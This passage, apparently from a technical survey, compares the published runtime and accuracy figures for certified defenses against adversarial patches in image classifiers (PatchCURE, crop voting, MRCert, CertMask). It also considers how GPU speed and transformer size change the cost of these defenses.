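The version of Xiang and colleagues' comparison published in 2024 seems to be the latest to time all these defenses on one GPU. In 2026, *MRCert* still compares its method mainly with PatchCURE and a crop-voting defense, but the times it gives are for certifying a whole test set. Lyu and colleagues compare CertMask with MSGreedyCutout, which has 82.4% clean and 64.9% certified accuracy, but they don't time either defense.

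Faster GPUs might not narrow the speed gap between crop voting and an undefended network. They reduce the time spent on arithmetic more than the fixed time needed to start each operation, so with small batches the ratio of crop voting's running time to the undefended network's could move closer to the number of crops. Larger transformers should have the opposite effect, because each operation involves more arithmetic.

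Published timings for larger transformers are scarce. PatchCURE with ViT-Large takes 3.3 times as long as an undefended ViT-Base. The larger network probably accounts for most of the slowdown, but Xiang and colleagues list no speed for an undefended ViT-Large.
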